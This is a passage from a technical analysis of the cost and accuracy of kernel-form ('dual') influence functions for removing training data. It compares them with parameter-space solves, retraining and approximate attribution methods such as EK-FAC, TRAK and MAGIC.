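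However, every step now passes all the retained examples through the network again, just as in parameter space. Conjugate gradient also needs about as many steps in either space, because $J_R^\top SJ_R$ and $S^{1/2}K_{RR}S^{1/2}$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues and $\lambda I$ is added to both. The only remaining saving is in the solver's own memory. With 1 billion parameters and 20,000 training outputs, the four vectors that conjugate gradient usually keeps take 16 GB in parameter space but less than a megabyte in the dual form, which then needs only one temporary vector of 4 GB for $J^\top v$.

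## When is the kernel computation faster than an exact solve in parameter space?

Once the kernel matrix $K$ is in memory, a solver step that uses it takes fewer operations than a step in parameter space if $nC^2$ is below about $2.5p$. On a graphics card the limit is much lower, because the card does arithmetic far faster than it reads a stored matrix. Building $K$ can also take longer than the solves it speeds up. Sun and Valaee measured shorter running times for the dual form on two small linearized networks, but did not count the time to build $K$.

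### Counting the operations in one step

Suppose a developer receives $Q$ removal requests. The total running times are

$$T_{\text{dual}}=T_{\text{build}}+Q\,(T_{\text{solve}}+T_{\text{map}}),\qquad T_{\text{param}}=Q\,T'_{\text{solve}} .$$

Here $T_{\text{build}}$ is the time to build $K$ once, $T_{\text{solve}}$ is the time to find $\Delta\alpha$ for one request, and $T_{\text{map}}$ is the time to turn $\Delta\alpha$ into new parameters or predictions. The parameter-space method needs only a solve. With conjugate gradient, solve time is the number of steps times the time per step.

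With $n_R=n-m$ retained examples, multiplying $K_{RR}$ by a vector takes $2(n_RC)^2$ operations, counting each multiplication and each addition as one. Sun and Valaee's version of the system does this twice per step, for a total of $4(n_RC)^2$ operations. The simpler version from the second section does it once.

In parameter space, the solver multiplies a vector by $J_R$, then by $S$, then by $J_R^\top$. A fully connected network uses each weight once per example, so a forward pass takes about $2p$ operations. Multiplying by $J_R$ takes another $4p$, because each layer has to combine its weights with the change in its inputs, and its inputs with the change in its weights. The backward pass for $J_R^\top$ takes $4p$ more. One step therefore takes about $10n_Rp$ operations, and the two methods break even when

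$$4(n_RC)^2=10\,n_R\,p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n_RC^2=2.5\,p .$$

Sun and Valaee attribute their speed-up to $nC$ being far smaller than $p$. That condition compares the numbers of unknowns, but the running time depends on $nC^2$. The largest $n$ at which the dual system has fewer unknowns is $C/2.5$ times the largest $n$ at which its steps take fewer operations. This factor is 4 for ten classes and 400 for ImageNet's 1,000. For the MNIST network, the two limits are 291,000 and about 73,000 images.

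In practice, the kernel matrix outgrows memory before the kernel computation stops being faster. Sun and Valaee's two graphics cards could hold the matrix for at most about 7,700 ten-class images, and at that size a dual step still takes only about a ninth as many operations as a parameter-space step.

#### More removals and shared weights

Removing data reduces computation more in the dual form, because the number of operations per step is proportional to $n_R^2$ in the dual form and to $n_R$ in parameter space. After removing 10% of the 2,000 MNIST images, a dual step takes 1.3 billion operations and a parameter-space step takes 52 billion, a ratio of 40. After removing 90%, they take 16 million and 5.8 billion, a ratio of 364.

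Convolutional networks shift the break-even further in favour of the kernel. They apply the same weights at many positions in an image, so a pass through the network takes many operations per parameter. If a forward pass uses each weight $\rho$ times on average, the break-even becomes $n_RC^2=2.5\,\rho\,p$.

Sun and Valaee's convolutional network has about 300,000 parameters, a tenth as many as the MNIST network. If each pooling layer halves the image's height and width, $\rho$ is about 170, and a forward pass takes 17 times as many operations as one through the MNIST network. With one output and 1,900 retained images, a parameter-space step takes about 67,000 times as many operations as a dual step. With two outputs, the ratio would be about 17,000.

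These ratios hold for the whole solve only if both solvers take the same number of steps. The simpler dual system, solved in its symmetric form, needs about as many steps as the parameter-space solve. Sun and Valaee's system contains an extra factor of $K_{RR}$, which can slow convergence. If it needed ten times as many steps, a 40-fold advantage per step would shrink to fourfold overall.

### Why the operation count overstates the gain

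Each entry of $K$ occupies four bytes, and a matrix-vector product uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. The RTX 3080 Ti, which Sun and Valaee used, can perform about 34 trillion 32-bit operations per second but read only about 912 GB per second from its memory. At that reading speed, the product runs at about 456 billion operations per second, roughly one seventy-fifth of the card's peak.

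The parameter-space step avoids most of this problem because it sends many images through each layer together. The card can then use a weight hundreds of times after reading it once, so the speed of the arithmetic limits how fast the step runs.

The table compares the two measures for Sun and Valaee's version of the system. The last column assumes the dual solver reads at full speed and the parameter-space solver calculates at full speed. A number above 1 means the dual step is faster.

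| Network and data | Retained images | Ratio of operations | Ratio of ideal times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1,800 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1,000 | 73 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 200 | 364 | 4.9 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, one output | 1,900 | 67,000 | 890 |

On this card, the two methods therefore take equal time when $n_RC^2$ is about $\rho p/30$ instead of $2.5\rho p$. With 1,800 MNIST images, an ideal dual step takes 2.8 milliseconds and an ideal parameter-space step takes 1.5. The simpler dual system would halve the dual time, making the two roughly equal.

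Real programs run slower than these ideal times, and by different amounts. Novak and colleagues found that their measured times for kernel computations often deviated from the operation counts, which they attribute to fixed overheads, the hardware, padding and the compiler. For the convolutional network, a single product with $K_{RR}$ would take only about 16 microseconds, and starting it could take just as long. An 890-fold speedup is therefore unlikely, although the dual step should still be much faster.

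A developer can recover some of the lost speed by handling several requests at once. Multiplying $K$ by 75 vectors at once reads the matrix only once but does 75 times as much arithmetic, which is about enough to keep the card busy. The requests have to share one matrix, so each vector keeps its full length and has zeros for its own removed examples. The developer can then no longer shrink the system by dropping those examples, but doing so would save little computation for small requests.

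Sun and Valaee use conjugate gradient in their experiments but mention that the matrix could be factored instead. A Cholesky factorization, the standard direct method for symmetric positive definite systems, takes about $(n_RC)^3/3$ operations. For 18,000 unknowns that is 1.9 trillion operations, which would take 0.06 seconds at the card's peak rate, about as long as 20 of the ideal conjugate gradient steps. Factorization reuses the entries it reads, so the card's reading speed matters less. In parameter space, the same method would take about $8\times10^{18}$ operations and need the 34-terabyte Hessian.

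### What it takes to build the kernel matrix

The direct way to build $K$ is to compute the gradient of every training output and multiply the Jacobian by its transpose. For the MNIST network, the multiplication alone takes $2(nC)^2p\approx2.3\times10^{15}$ operations. Novak and colleagues call this method Jacobian contraction and compare it with two others.

The second method uses kernel-vector products. It takes the gradient of one output on one image and pushes it forward through the network for every other image. Each forward pass gives a column of $C$ kernel values, so the number of passes grows with $n^2C$ instead of $n^2C^2$. For the MNIST network, this takes about $5\times10^{14}$ operations.

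The third method, structured derivatives, uses the outer-product form of the gradients from the previous section. This reduces the inner product of two gradients to about one multiplication per unit in the layer, instead of one per weight. The three hidden layers of the MNIST network have 3,072 units in total, so filling in the matrix takes $2(nC)^2\times3{,}072\approx2.5\times10^{12}$ operations. Passing the images through the network adds about 5%.

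The next table gives the number of requests after which each method would have saved as many operations as it added. It assumes that a solve takes 100 steps in either space, and it does not account for running time.

| Method | Operations | Equivalent parameter-space steps | Requests to repay, 10% removed | Requests to repay, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian contraction | $2.3\times10^{15}$ | 40,000 | about 460 | about 4,000 |
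| Kernel-vector products | $5\times10^{14}$ | 8,000 | about 90 | about 800 |
| Structured derivatives | $2.6\times10^{12}$ | 45 | 1 | 5 |

The dual form has its biggest relative advantage when many images are removed, but it then takes more requests to recover the time spent building the full kernel matrix. A parameter-space solve on 200 images is already fairly quick, so each request saves less time. For a single large removal, one can build only the block of the matrix for the retained images, which takes about a hundredth of the work when 90% of the images are removed.

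If we estimate running time from ideal hardware speeds instead of operation counts, building the kernel matrix might never save time overall for small removals from this network, because the dual steps would be no faster than the steps in parameter space.

#### When direct multiplication is enough

Structured derivatives matter most for fully connected networks. In general, the direct method computes one forward pass and $C$ backward passes per example, then multiplies the gradients. Measured in parameter-space steps on the full training set, it takes about

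$$\frac{1+2C}{5}+\frac{nC^2}{5\rho}.$$

The first term is the computation needed for the gradients, and the second is the computation needed to multiply them. For the MNIST network, $\rho=1$ and the second term is 40,000. For the convolutional network, the two terms add up to about 3 with one output and about 10 with two. In both of these cases, the kernel matrix saves at least as much computation during the first solve as it took to build.

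Language models also use each weight many times per example, roughly once per token. If each review in the previous section's film-review example has 200 tokens, then with 1 billion parameters, 1,000 reviews and two label words, the direct method takes about as many operations as five parameter-space steps. The Jacobian would fill 8 TB, so the software would have to keep parts of it on disk or recompute some gradients, which adds time. Even so, the direct method would be much faster than a parameter-space solve of 100 steps.

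In Novak and colleagues' measurements on a fully connected network with ten layers, structured derivatives were consistently fastest. They took less time than computing the Jacobian alone, since they never form the gradients for the weights. They also needed less memory and could handle layers up to eight times as wide. For full-size ImageNet models with 1,000 outputs, structured derivatives were often the only method that could compute the whole 1,000-by-1,000 block for a pair of images. Kernel-vector products were usually faster than Jacobian contraction on those models with 1,000 outputs, but slower with one output.

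The Neural Tangents software library provides all three methods, and it can count the operations each requires and automatically choose the one with the fewest. Sun and Valaee used this library, so they had a fast way to build $K$.

### Using the same matrix for many questions

$K$ depends on the training inputs and the reference parameters but not on which examples are removed, so the same matrix can be reused for every removal request. It can also be reused when the labels or the penalty change, as long as the reference parameters stay the same. A kernel computed at the trained parameters must be recomputed after such a change, because those parameters depend on both the labels and the penalty.

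For small requests, one can reuse more than the matrix. The third section gave a formula for removing a single example from a model with one output, with a fixed penalty. It extends to any removed set $F$ and any number of outputs:

$$\Delta\alpha=-G_{:F}\,z,\qquad G_{FF}\,z=\alpha^*_F,\qquad G=S^{1/2}\big(\lambda I+S^{1/2}KS^{1/2}\big)^{-1}S^{1/2}.$$

Here $S$ covers all the training examples, and $z$ is any solution of the small system in the middle. The formula also works for softmax cross-entropy. $G_{FF}$ is then singular, but the system still has a solution because each example's dual coefficients sum to zero across the classes.

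For 2,000 MNIST images, computing $G$ takes about $8\times10^{12}$ operations, or roughly a quarter of a second at the card's peak rate. Removing one image then means solving a 10-by-10 system and multiplying ten columns of $G$ by the result, which takes about 400,000 operations. A single conjugate gradient step with the full kernel matrix takes 4,000 times as many. Even removing 200 images takes no more operations than two or three conjugate gradient steps.

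To explain a prediction, a user may want to know which of the 2,000 images influenced it most. Sun and Valaee's procedure needs a separate solve for each image, which takes about $3\times10^{14}$ operations in total at 100 steps per solve. The first-order shortcut in parameter space scores all the images with one solve for the test loss, which takes about $6\times10^{12}$ operations. Applying the dual solver separately to each image therefore takes about 55 times as many operations as the shortcut. Computing $G$ takes about as many operations as the shortcut, and the estimates from $G$ account for leverage.

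#### From coefficients to predictions

Mapping $\Delta\alpha$ back to parameters takes one forward and one backward pass over the training set. For the MNIST network, this takes about $3.5\times10^{10}$ operations, fewer than one parameter-space step requires.

To predict outputs, Sun and Valaee multiply $\Delta\alpha$ by the kernel values between the test inputs and the training inputs. For a finite network, computing these values for one new test image takes about 1.2 billion operations, even with structured derivatives. If the parameter change is already known, a single forward derivative gives the same answer in about 17 million operations. For more than about 30 new test images, computing the parameter change first takes fewer operations than computing the kernel values. Storing the kernel values becomes worthwhile when the developer evaluates the same test images for many different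 removals.

### Sun and Valaee's running-time experiment

Sun and Valaee compared the two forms on two networks, both linearized around their initial parameters. The first was the MNIST network from the earlier sections. They trained it on 200 images of each digit, with cross-entropy, $\lambda=0.01$ and full-batch gradient descent. They then removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the images at random from all ten classes.

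The second was the convolutional network, which has three convolutional layers of 128 channels with 3-by-3 filters, each followed by a ReLU and average pooling. Its training set had 1,000 aeroplanes and 1,000 automobiles from CIFAR-10. Sun and Valaee trained it with squared error, $\lambda=0.1$ and momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries over part of each previous step. They removed the same percentages, but only from the aeroplanes, so 1,100 images remained at the highest percentage.

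All the experiments ran on two RTX 3080 Ti cards and measured two running times. The cold time covers the first run in a new process, including compilation and memory allocation, and matters to a developer with only one request. The warm time averages five further runs and matters for repeated requests. Both times start with $K$ already computed and stored.

They tested two versions of the dual solver, one with the kernel matrix on a single card and one with the matrix split across two cards. In the May 2026 version of the paper, they report that both were faster than the parameter-space solve at every removal level, for both networks. In the revised version, they claim only that both were generally faster. The split version had shorter cold times but longer warm times than the single-card version. Each card in the split version reads only half the matrix, so the longer warm times suggest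 that communication between the cards took more time than the split saved on reading.

The result for the convolutional network fits the large advantage predicted by the cost model. For the MNIST network, the model predicts a clear gain at 90% removal but none at 10% if both programs run at the card's limits. The gain measured at low removal levels is therefore probably due to the parameter-space solver running well below the card's peak rate, as programs made up of many small operations often do. Better code could narrow that gap.

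The cold times are harder to interpret because they include compilation, which may take longer than the solve on problems this small. In parameter space, the compiler has to process the derivatives of the whole network, while the dual solve consists mostly of matrix products. The warm times come from repeated requests of the same size. JAX, the software that Sun and Valaee used, normally recompiles a function when the size of its inputs changes, so requests of varying sizes could add back some of the compilation time. Padding the retained set to a fixed size avoids this but makes the system larger.

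Leaving out the construction of $K$ is reasonable for a developer with many requests, but it favours the dual form in the cold comparison, which is meant to represent a single request. Constructing $K$ may take little work with structured derivatives, but with Jacobian contraction it would take at least 68 seconds for the MNIST network.

#### Accuracy

Sun and Valaee also measured the relative distance between the estimated and retrained parameters, and the accuracy on the removed images. The estimated model should classify these images about as accurately as a model trained without them. The two forms gave similar results on both measures and stayed close to retraining.

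The two forms agree, as the algebra predicts, because both compute the same Newton step on a linearized model. This mainly confirms that the dual solver's speed advantage did not come simply from stopping too early. The convolutional network is the harder test of forgetting because removing up to 900 of the 1,000 aeroplane examples leaves the classes very unequal, although the estimate is exact in theory under squared error.

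Sun and Valaee's baseline is weaker than leaving the trained parameters unchanged. They added random noise to the parameters, with the same length as the true parameter change. In a space with millions of dimensions, this noise is almost perpendicular to the true change, so the noisy model ends up about $\sqrt2$ times as far from the retrained model as the original model was.

### Would it be faster just to retrain?

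Sun and Valaee's comparison does not include the running time of retraining, which is a practical alternative for models this small. A full-batch gradient step on the linearized network multiplies by $J_R$ and then by $J_R^\top$, just like a Hessian-vector product, so retraining for 4,000 steps takes as many operations as 4,000 steps of the parameter-space solver. For 1,800 MNIST images, that is $2.1\times10^{14}$ operations, or about six seconds at the card's peak rate. Even at a tenth of that rate, retraining would take only about a minute.

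Computing influence is faster than retraining mainly because conjugate gradient converges faster than gradient descent. The number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number for gradient descent, but only with its square root for conjugate gradient. If the condition number is 1,000, conjugate gradient needs roughly 30 times fewer steps. But a developer can also retrain with conjugate gradient, which removes this advantage.

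For a linear model with squared error, the Newton step is exact, so the two are the same calculation. Sun and Valaee's experiment with the convolutional network therefore compares two ways of retraining a linear model exactly, one in parameter space and one with the kernel.

With cross-entropy, retraining takes several Newton steps instead of one. If three or four steps are enough, exact retraining takes three or four times as long as the influence estimate. A developer who has $K$ in memory and must delete data could take the extra steps.

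One dual solve saves more time over retraining if the deployed model is the original nonlinear network. Retraining that network from scratch takes thousands of passes over the data, and the stored kernel matrix can't replace them. But the dual solve's estimate is only as accurate as the linearization.

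## How does it compare with approximate methods for large models?

For models with billions of parameters, researchers rarely attempt an exact solve. They replace the Hessian with something smaller or compress the gradients, and accept some error. Sun and Valaee propose dual influence to avoid that error, but their experiments compare it only with exact conjugate gradient and random noise, and no later paper appears to have tested it against the approximate methods. This comparison therefore relies on algebra and on experiments that test the other methods against retraining.

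### Cheaper ways to use the whole Hessian

Koh and Liang found conjugate gradient slow on large datasets, so they turned to stochastic estimation. To find $H^{-1}v$ for a gradient $v$, a common version starts from zero and repeats

$$s_{j+1}=s_j+c\,(v-H_js_j),$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian on a small random batch and $c$ is a small constant. This is stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic function that conjugate gradient minimizes. The matrix to invert is still the $p$-by-$p$ Hessian, but nobody has to store it, and each step needs only a few examples.

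The error comes from batch noise and from stopping early. Even without noise, $J$ steps recover only a fraction $1-(1-ch)^J$ of the answer along a direction with curvature $h$. If the curvatures range from 0.01 to 10 and $c=0.1$, then 1,000 steps recover 63% of the answer in the flattest direction, and recovering 99% takes about 4,600. The flattest directions matter most because the inverse Hessian amplifies them. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) also notes that iterative methods often need thousands of steps.

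Sun and Valaee cite Basu and colleagues as finding that stochastic estimation can make influence estimates unreliable in deep networks. Hong and colleagues describe the same work more broadly, saying that the estimates could disagree with retraining and were sensitive to network depth, regularization and the choice of test example. They also cite a later study by Epifano and colleagues that attributes part of the effect to how Basu and colleagues ran the evaluation. The results of Basu and colleagues are therefore weak evidence that stochastic estimation was the main problem.

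Arnoldi iteration multiplies a starting vector by the Hessian repeatedly and uses the results to find the $r$ directions of strongest curvature. If the columns of $V$ hold these directions and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ their curvatures, then

$$H^{-1}v\approx V\Lambda^{-1}V^\top v .$$

The matrix to invert is $r$ by $r$, and inverting it means dividing by $r$ numbers. The approximation loses everything outside the chosen directions, including the flat directions. Sun and Valaee report that Schioppa and colleagues used this method on vision transformers with up to 300 million parameters. At that size, storing 100 directions takes 120 GB.

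### Splitting the Hessian by layer

The most widely used approximation for language models is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Grosse and colleagues applied to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Like dual influence, it starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix, which omits the model's own curvature. It then ignores all interactions between layers, so each layer's matrix can be inverted separately.

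A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units has about a million weights, so its matrix would still fill 4.4 terabytes. K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds, replaces it with a Kronecker product of two small matrices:

$$G_\ell\approx A_\ell\otimes D_\ell .$$

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the factor $A_\ell$ as the average of the products of the layer's inputs with each other, and the factor $D_\ell$ as the same average for the gradients with respect to the values the layer computes. Each factor has 1,024 rows here, and together they take 8 MB. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so the large matrix never has to be formed.

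This factorization treats a layer's inputs and output gradients as independent, which can give the wrong result even for a single weight and two training examples. If the input and output gradient are both 2 on one example and both 0 on the other, the mean squared weight gradient is 8. If the input is 2 and the output gradient is 0 on one example, and the values are swapped on the other, the mean squared weight gradient is 0. K-FAC gives 4 in both cases because it averages the squared inputs and squared output gradients separately, then multiplies the two averages.

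EK-FAC keeps the directions that the two factors define but measures the mean squared gradient along each one, so it gets both cases right. With many weights, the directions can be wrong, and EK-FAC can't correct them. An error bound in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* depends only on the eigenvalues because it assumes EK-FAC has the right directions. Hong and colleagues found that the directions got worse as networks got deeper, so the bound can be too low.

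Ignoring interactions between layers can cause large errors too. Suppose ten layers have one weight each, and a model's output has a gradient of 1 with respect to every weight. There is one training example, the loss is half the squared error, and $\lambda=1$. The kernel value is 10, so the example's leverage is $10/11$, or 0.91. A layer-by-layer method gives each layer a curvature of 2 and a leverage of $1/2$. These leverages add up to 5, although true leverage can't exceed 1. The method's first-order estimate is 5.5 times too large, and dividing it by $1-5$ to correct for leverage would reverse its sign. The kernel form avoids this error because it adds up the layers' contributions before inverting anything.

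### TRAK is a compressed version of the kernel form

TRAK (Park et al., 2023) is the method most similar to dual influence. It linearizes the network around its trained parameters and usually treats each example as having one output, such as the margin. It then compresses each output gradient to $d$ numbers by random projection, which gives an $n \times d$ matrix $\Phi$.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, write out the full formula for removing example $i$. With a penalty added, the change in the output for a test input is

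$$\frac{u_i\,\phi_t^\top Q^{-1}\phi_i}{1-s_i\,\phi_i^\top Q^{-1}\phi_i},\qquad Q=\lambda I+\Phi^\top S\,\Phi .$$

Here $\phi_i$ and $\phi_t$ are the projected gradients of the training and test outputs, and $u_i$ and $s_i$ are the slope and curvature of the loss on example $i$. Without the projection, this is the Newton step for a single removal. With it, the matrix to invert has only $d$ rows. The push-through identity shows the connection to the kernel:

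$$\phi_t^\top Q^{-1}\Phi^\top=\hat K(x_t,X)\,\big(\lambda I+S\hat K\big)^{-1},\qquad \hat K=\Phi\Phi^\top .$$

The right-hand side is the dual calculation with $\hat K$ in place of $K$. TRAK doesn't need to build $\hat K$ because it stores $\Phi$ and the small matrix $Q$.

With one output per example, the exact kernel matrix has $n^2$ entries and $\Phi$ has $nd$, so projection saves memory only when there are more examples than projected dimensions. With $d=4{,}096$, the kernel matrix for a million examples takes 4 TB and $\Phi$ takes 16 GB. For 1,000 examples, the kernel matrix takes 4 MB and $\Phi$ takes 16 MB.

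TRAK usually leaves out the denominator and replaces $S$ with the identity, so it gives a first-order estimate that doesn't correct for leverage. It also averages over several trained models to reduce the effect of random initialization and training order.

#### How much does each step of TRAK distort?

Tong and colleagues analysed the steps separately for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The linearization error was of the same order as the influence, while the error from using a single Newton step was negligible. Projection shrinks an example's influence on its own prediction to about $d/p$ of its original size, but its influence on unrelated predictions only to about $\sqrt{d/p}$, so important examples no longer stand out if $d$ is too small.

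The test used a three-class model with 200 parameters. The score was the 5th percentile of examples' influence on themselves, divided by the 95th percentile of their influence on unrelated inputs. A ratio above 1 means that the two groups are mostly separate.

| Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.66 |
| Linearized model, retrained | 1.49 |
| Linearized model, Newton step | 1.49 |
| Projection to 100 dimensions | 1.11 |
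| Projection to 50 dimensions | 0.89 |
| Projection to 20 dimensions | 0.42 |

These theorems don't cover large networks, which usually have more parameters than training outputs. For these networks, the projection only has to preserve the kernel matrix, so the number of projected dimensions should be large compared with the number of training outputs rather than with $p$.

#### Projecting each layer separately

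A random matrix for projecting the whole gradient is enormous, so newer software often projects one layer at a time. A layer's gradient is a sum of outer products of inputs and output gradients, and the software projects the two separately. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shrinks each input and each output gradient to 64 numbers, so the largest layers of a 7-billion-parameter model need 4,096 numbers per example instead of 68 million. With this compression, Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a model with about 110 billion parameters, using four graphics cards.

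TrackStar, a method for pretraining data, also compresses the gradients. It inverts one small matrix per layer, built from the products of compressed gradients, and then scales every gradient to length one. The scaling keeps unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking but discards the information needed to predict the size of a change.

The next table compares the methods on Sun and Valaee's MNIST network with 2,000 images. The storage figures cover what each method keeps for repeated use.

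| Method | Rows in the matrix to invert | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic estimation | 2.9 million, never stored | tens of MB |
| Arnoldi iteration, 100 directions | 100 | 1.2 GB |
| EK-FAC | at most 1,024 per factor | 40 MB |
| TRAK, 4,096 dimensions, one output per image | 4,096 | 100 MB |
| Dual influence, ten outputs per image | at most 20,000 | 1.6 GB |

Dual influence needs the most memory, but it is the only method here that stores enough to reproduce the linearized model's exact Newton step.

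### Do better Hessians give better influence estimates?

Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 tiny images of handwritten digits. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodelling score, which uses a rank correlation to compare the predicted and actual effects of training on different subsets of the data. Each setting took about 5,000 retraining runs.

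The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix generally gave the best scores, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table shows each step's share of the total loss of accuracy from the full Hessian to K-FAC, for a network with eight layers of 16 units. A negative share means that the score improved at that step.

| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
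|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the model's curvature | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignore interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Use EK-FAC's directions | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Use K-FAC's eigenvalues | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Dual influence with a kernel at the trained parameters makes only the approximation in the first row. It would therefore avoid the steps that account for 95% of the loss in score after 1,000 epochs, but only 28% after 10. The total loss was smaller after 1,000 epochs because the methods' scores moved closer together as training converged.

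The error in the Hessian poorly predicted the loss of accuracy. After 10 epochs, omitting the model's curvature caused under 4% of the matrix error but most of the drop in the score. These results may not hold for large models, and they depend on a cutoff that Hong and colleagues used in place of a penalty. The kernel form would also have saved nothing here, because the network has only about 3,000 parameters, far fewer than the training set's 16,170 outputs.

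Some researchers try to keep EK-FAC's speed while removing its error. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) finds that EK-FAC works less well for convolutional networks than for fully connected ones. Hong and colleagues describe its method, ASTRA, as using EK-FAC to speed up a stochastic solver, which then corrects the result. ASTRA needs fewer steps than the stochastic solver alone and gives more accurate attributions than EK-FAC.

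### Methods that avoid inverting the Hessian

Bayesian influence functions replace the inverse Hessian with sampling. The method draws many parameter vectors near the trained ones, favouring those with low training loss, and measures how the losses on a training example and a test example vary together. If the loss is quadratic, the covariance of the samples is proportional to the inverse Hessian, so the covariance of the two losses gives the usual influence score to first order. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the method matches the best classical methods and scales better with model size. Its advantage is greatest when there are only a few targeted queries, because preparing EK-FAC would then take most of the time. Part of the error is sampling noise, which falls only with the square root of the number of independent samples.

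One can also differentiate through the training run. Give each training example a weight $w_i$, so that a gradient descent step is

$$\theta^{(k+1)}=\theta^{(k)}-\eta\sum_i w_i\nabla L_i(\theta^{(k)}).$$

The final test loss is then a function of all the weights. To find its derivatives, start with the gradient $q$ of the test loss at the end of training and work backwards:

$$q^{(k)}=\big(I-\eta H^{(k)}\big)q^{(k+1)},\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial w_i}=-\eta\sum_k q^{(k+1)\top}\nabla L_i(\theta^{(k)}).$$

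Each step uses the Hessian at that point in training, $H^{(k)}$, without inverting it. If the Hessian and the example's gradient stayed constant and training ran long enough, the sum would give the usual influence function. The method doesn't require them to stay constant, the model to be linear or training to have converged. It is still first-order in the weights, so it doesn't correct for leverage.

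MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, uses these derivatives to predict the effect of removing data. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one backward pass scores all training examples for one test query and takes about as much computation as training. A thousand separate queries would therefore take about a thousand times as much. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computed such derivatives for models with up to 2 billion parameters, but the training procedures had to be adapted so that the derivatives predicted the effect of small changes.

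The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) avoids storing them all by saving some and recomputing the rest. Its new scheme saves a number of checkpoints proportional to the square root of the number of steps. For 10,000 steps, that is on the order of 100 checkpoints, which would take about 1.2 TB for a billion-parameter model trained with Adam.

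### Scores against retraining

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They compared four methods with the results of 400 retraining runs, using 50 test queries. SOURCE is related to MAGIC but requires less computation, because it divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and Hessian as constant within each.

| Method | Linear datamodelling score |
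|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

The large gap between MAGIC and the others has several causes. EK-FAC and TrackStar approximate the Hessian, but they also use only the final parameters, ignoring the training path. So this experiment doesn't show how much an exact solve would improve on EK-FAC. SOURCE also approximates the Hessian but scores higher than EK-FAC, which suggests that the training path matters.

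Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned with low-rank updates on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to hazardous knowledge. Filtering out the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-2. They trained it for one epoch on 512 sequences of 128 tokens, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. AdamW-influence, which also follows the training path and accounts for the optimizer, had a mean rank correlation of 0.845 with the actual effects, and MAGIC had 0.833. These numbers aren't comparable with Quirke and colleagues' scores, because removing one sequence has a much smaller effect than removing a large subset.

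A method can give plausible results and still predict the effects of retraining poorly. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) studied short stretches of training in models with 86 and 152 million parameters as they learned arithmetic. A plain comparison of gradients gave a plausible ranking, with arithmetic text as helpful and web text as harmful. But when tested against retraining, it scored between −0.08 and 0.21, while MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99.

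Random variation between training runs also affects these comparisons. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) averages EK-FAC scores over 10 to 30 trained models, depending on the dataset. Averaging dual influence scores computed at the trained parameters would require a new kernel matrix for each model.

### When does an exact solve help?

An approximate solver introduces another source of error, as Sun and Valaee say, but the errors can partly cancel, so their sum is only the worst case. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, the 5th percentile of an example's influence on itself was 0.111 with retraining, 0.180 with linearization, and 0.135 with linearization followed by projection to 150 dimensions. Projection made the size of the influence more accurate but the ranking worse.

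Solver error is the main problem when the model is linear or nearly linear and training has converged. With squared-error loss, the exact Newton step then reproduces retraining, so any error comes from the solver. This situation is common when a developer freezes a network and trains only a final linear layer. Hong and colleagues' results after 1,000 epochs suggest the same for small nonlinear networks.

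Nonlinearity is the main problem if the parameters move far during training or if retraining can end at a different minimum. For example, both exact forms became unreliable in Sun and Valaee's penalty experiment when the penalty was weak. Early stopping has a similar effect. For the small transformer that Bae and colleagues studied, solver error made up only about 2% of the sum of the five gaps they measured.

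A developer can measure solver error without retraining by multiplying the estimated parameter change by the exact Hessian and comparing the product with the gradient that went into the solver, as Hong and colleagues did. If the two match but the estimate still disagrees with a few retraining runs, a better solver will not help.

### One thousand fine-tuning examples

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to classify 1,000 film reviews, using the difference between the scores of two label words as the only output. The exact kernel matrix takes 4 MB. For a model with the dimensions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the uncompressed EK-FAC factors would take about 29 GB. TRAK with 16,384 projected dimensions would store 66 MB of features and add error.

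Each gradient is a sum over tokens, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues give two exact ways to compute the inner products that make up the matrix. The first compares every token in one text with every token in the other. The second adds up each text's full gradient before taking the inner product. For 200-token reviews and one of this model's largest layers, the second method takes about 25 times fewer operations.

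If the developer penalizes distance from the pre-trained parameters and trains to convergence, dual influence has a clear advantage over EK-FAC and TRAK because it keeps the interactions between layers, corrects for leverage and can estimate the new parameters. If fine-tuning stops after a few epochs with Adam, the evidence favours MAGIC or AdamW-influence, at least for a small number of queries. With a thousand examples, the developer can also retrain quickly enough to check either estimate.

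The kernel method loses its advantage if the same model is trained to write reviews instead of classifying them. The full kernel matrix becomes too large to store, while EK-FAC's factors stay the same size.

### A pretraining corpus

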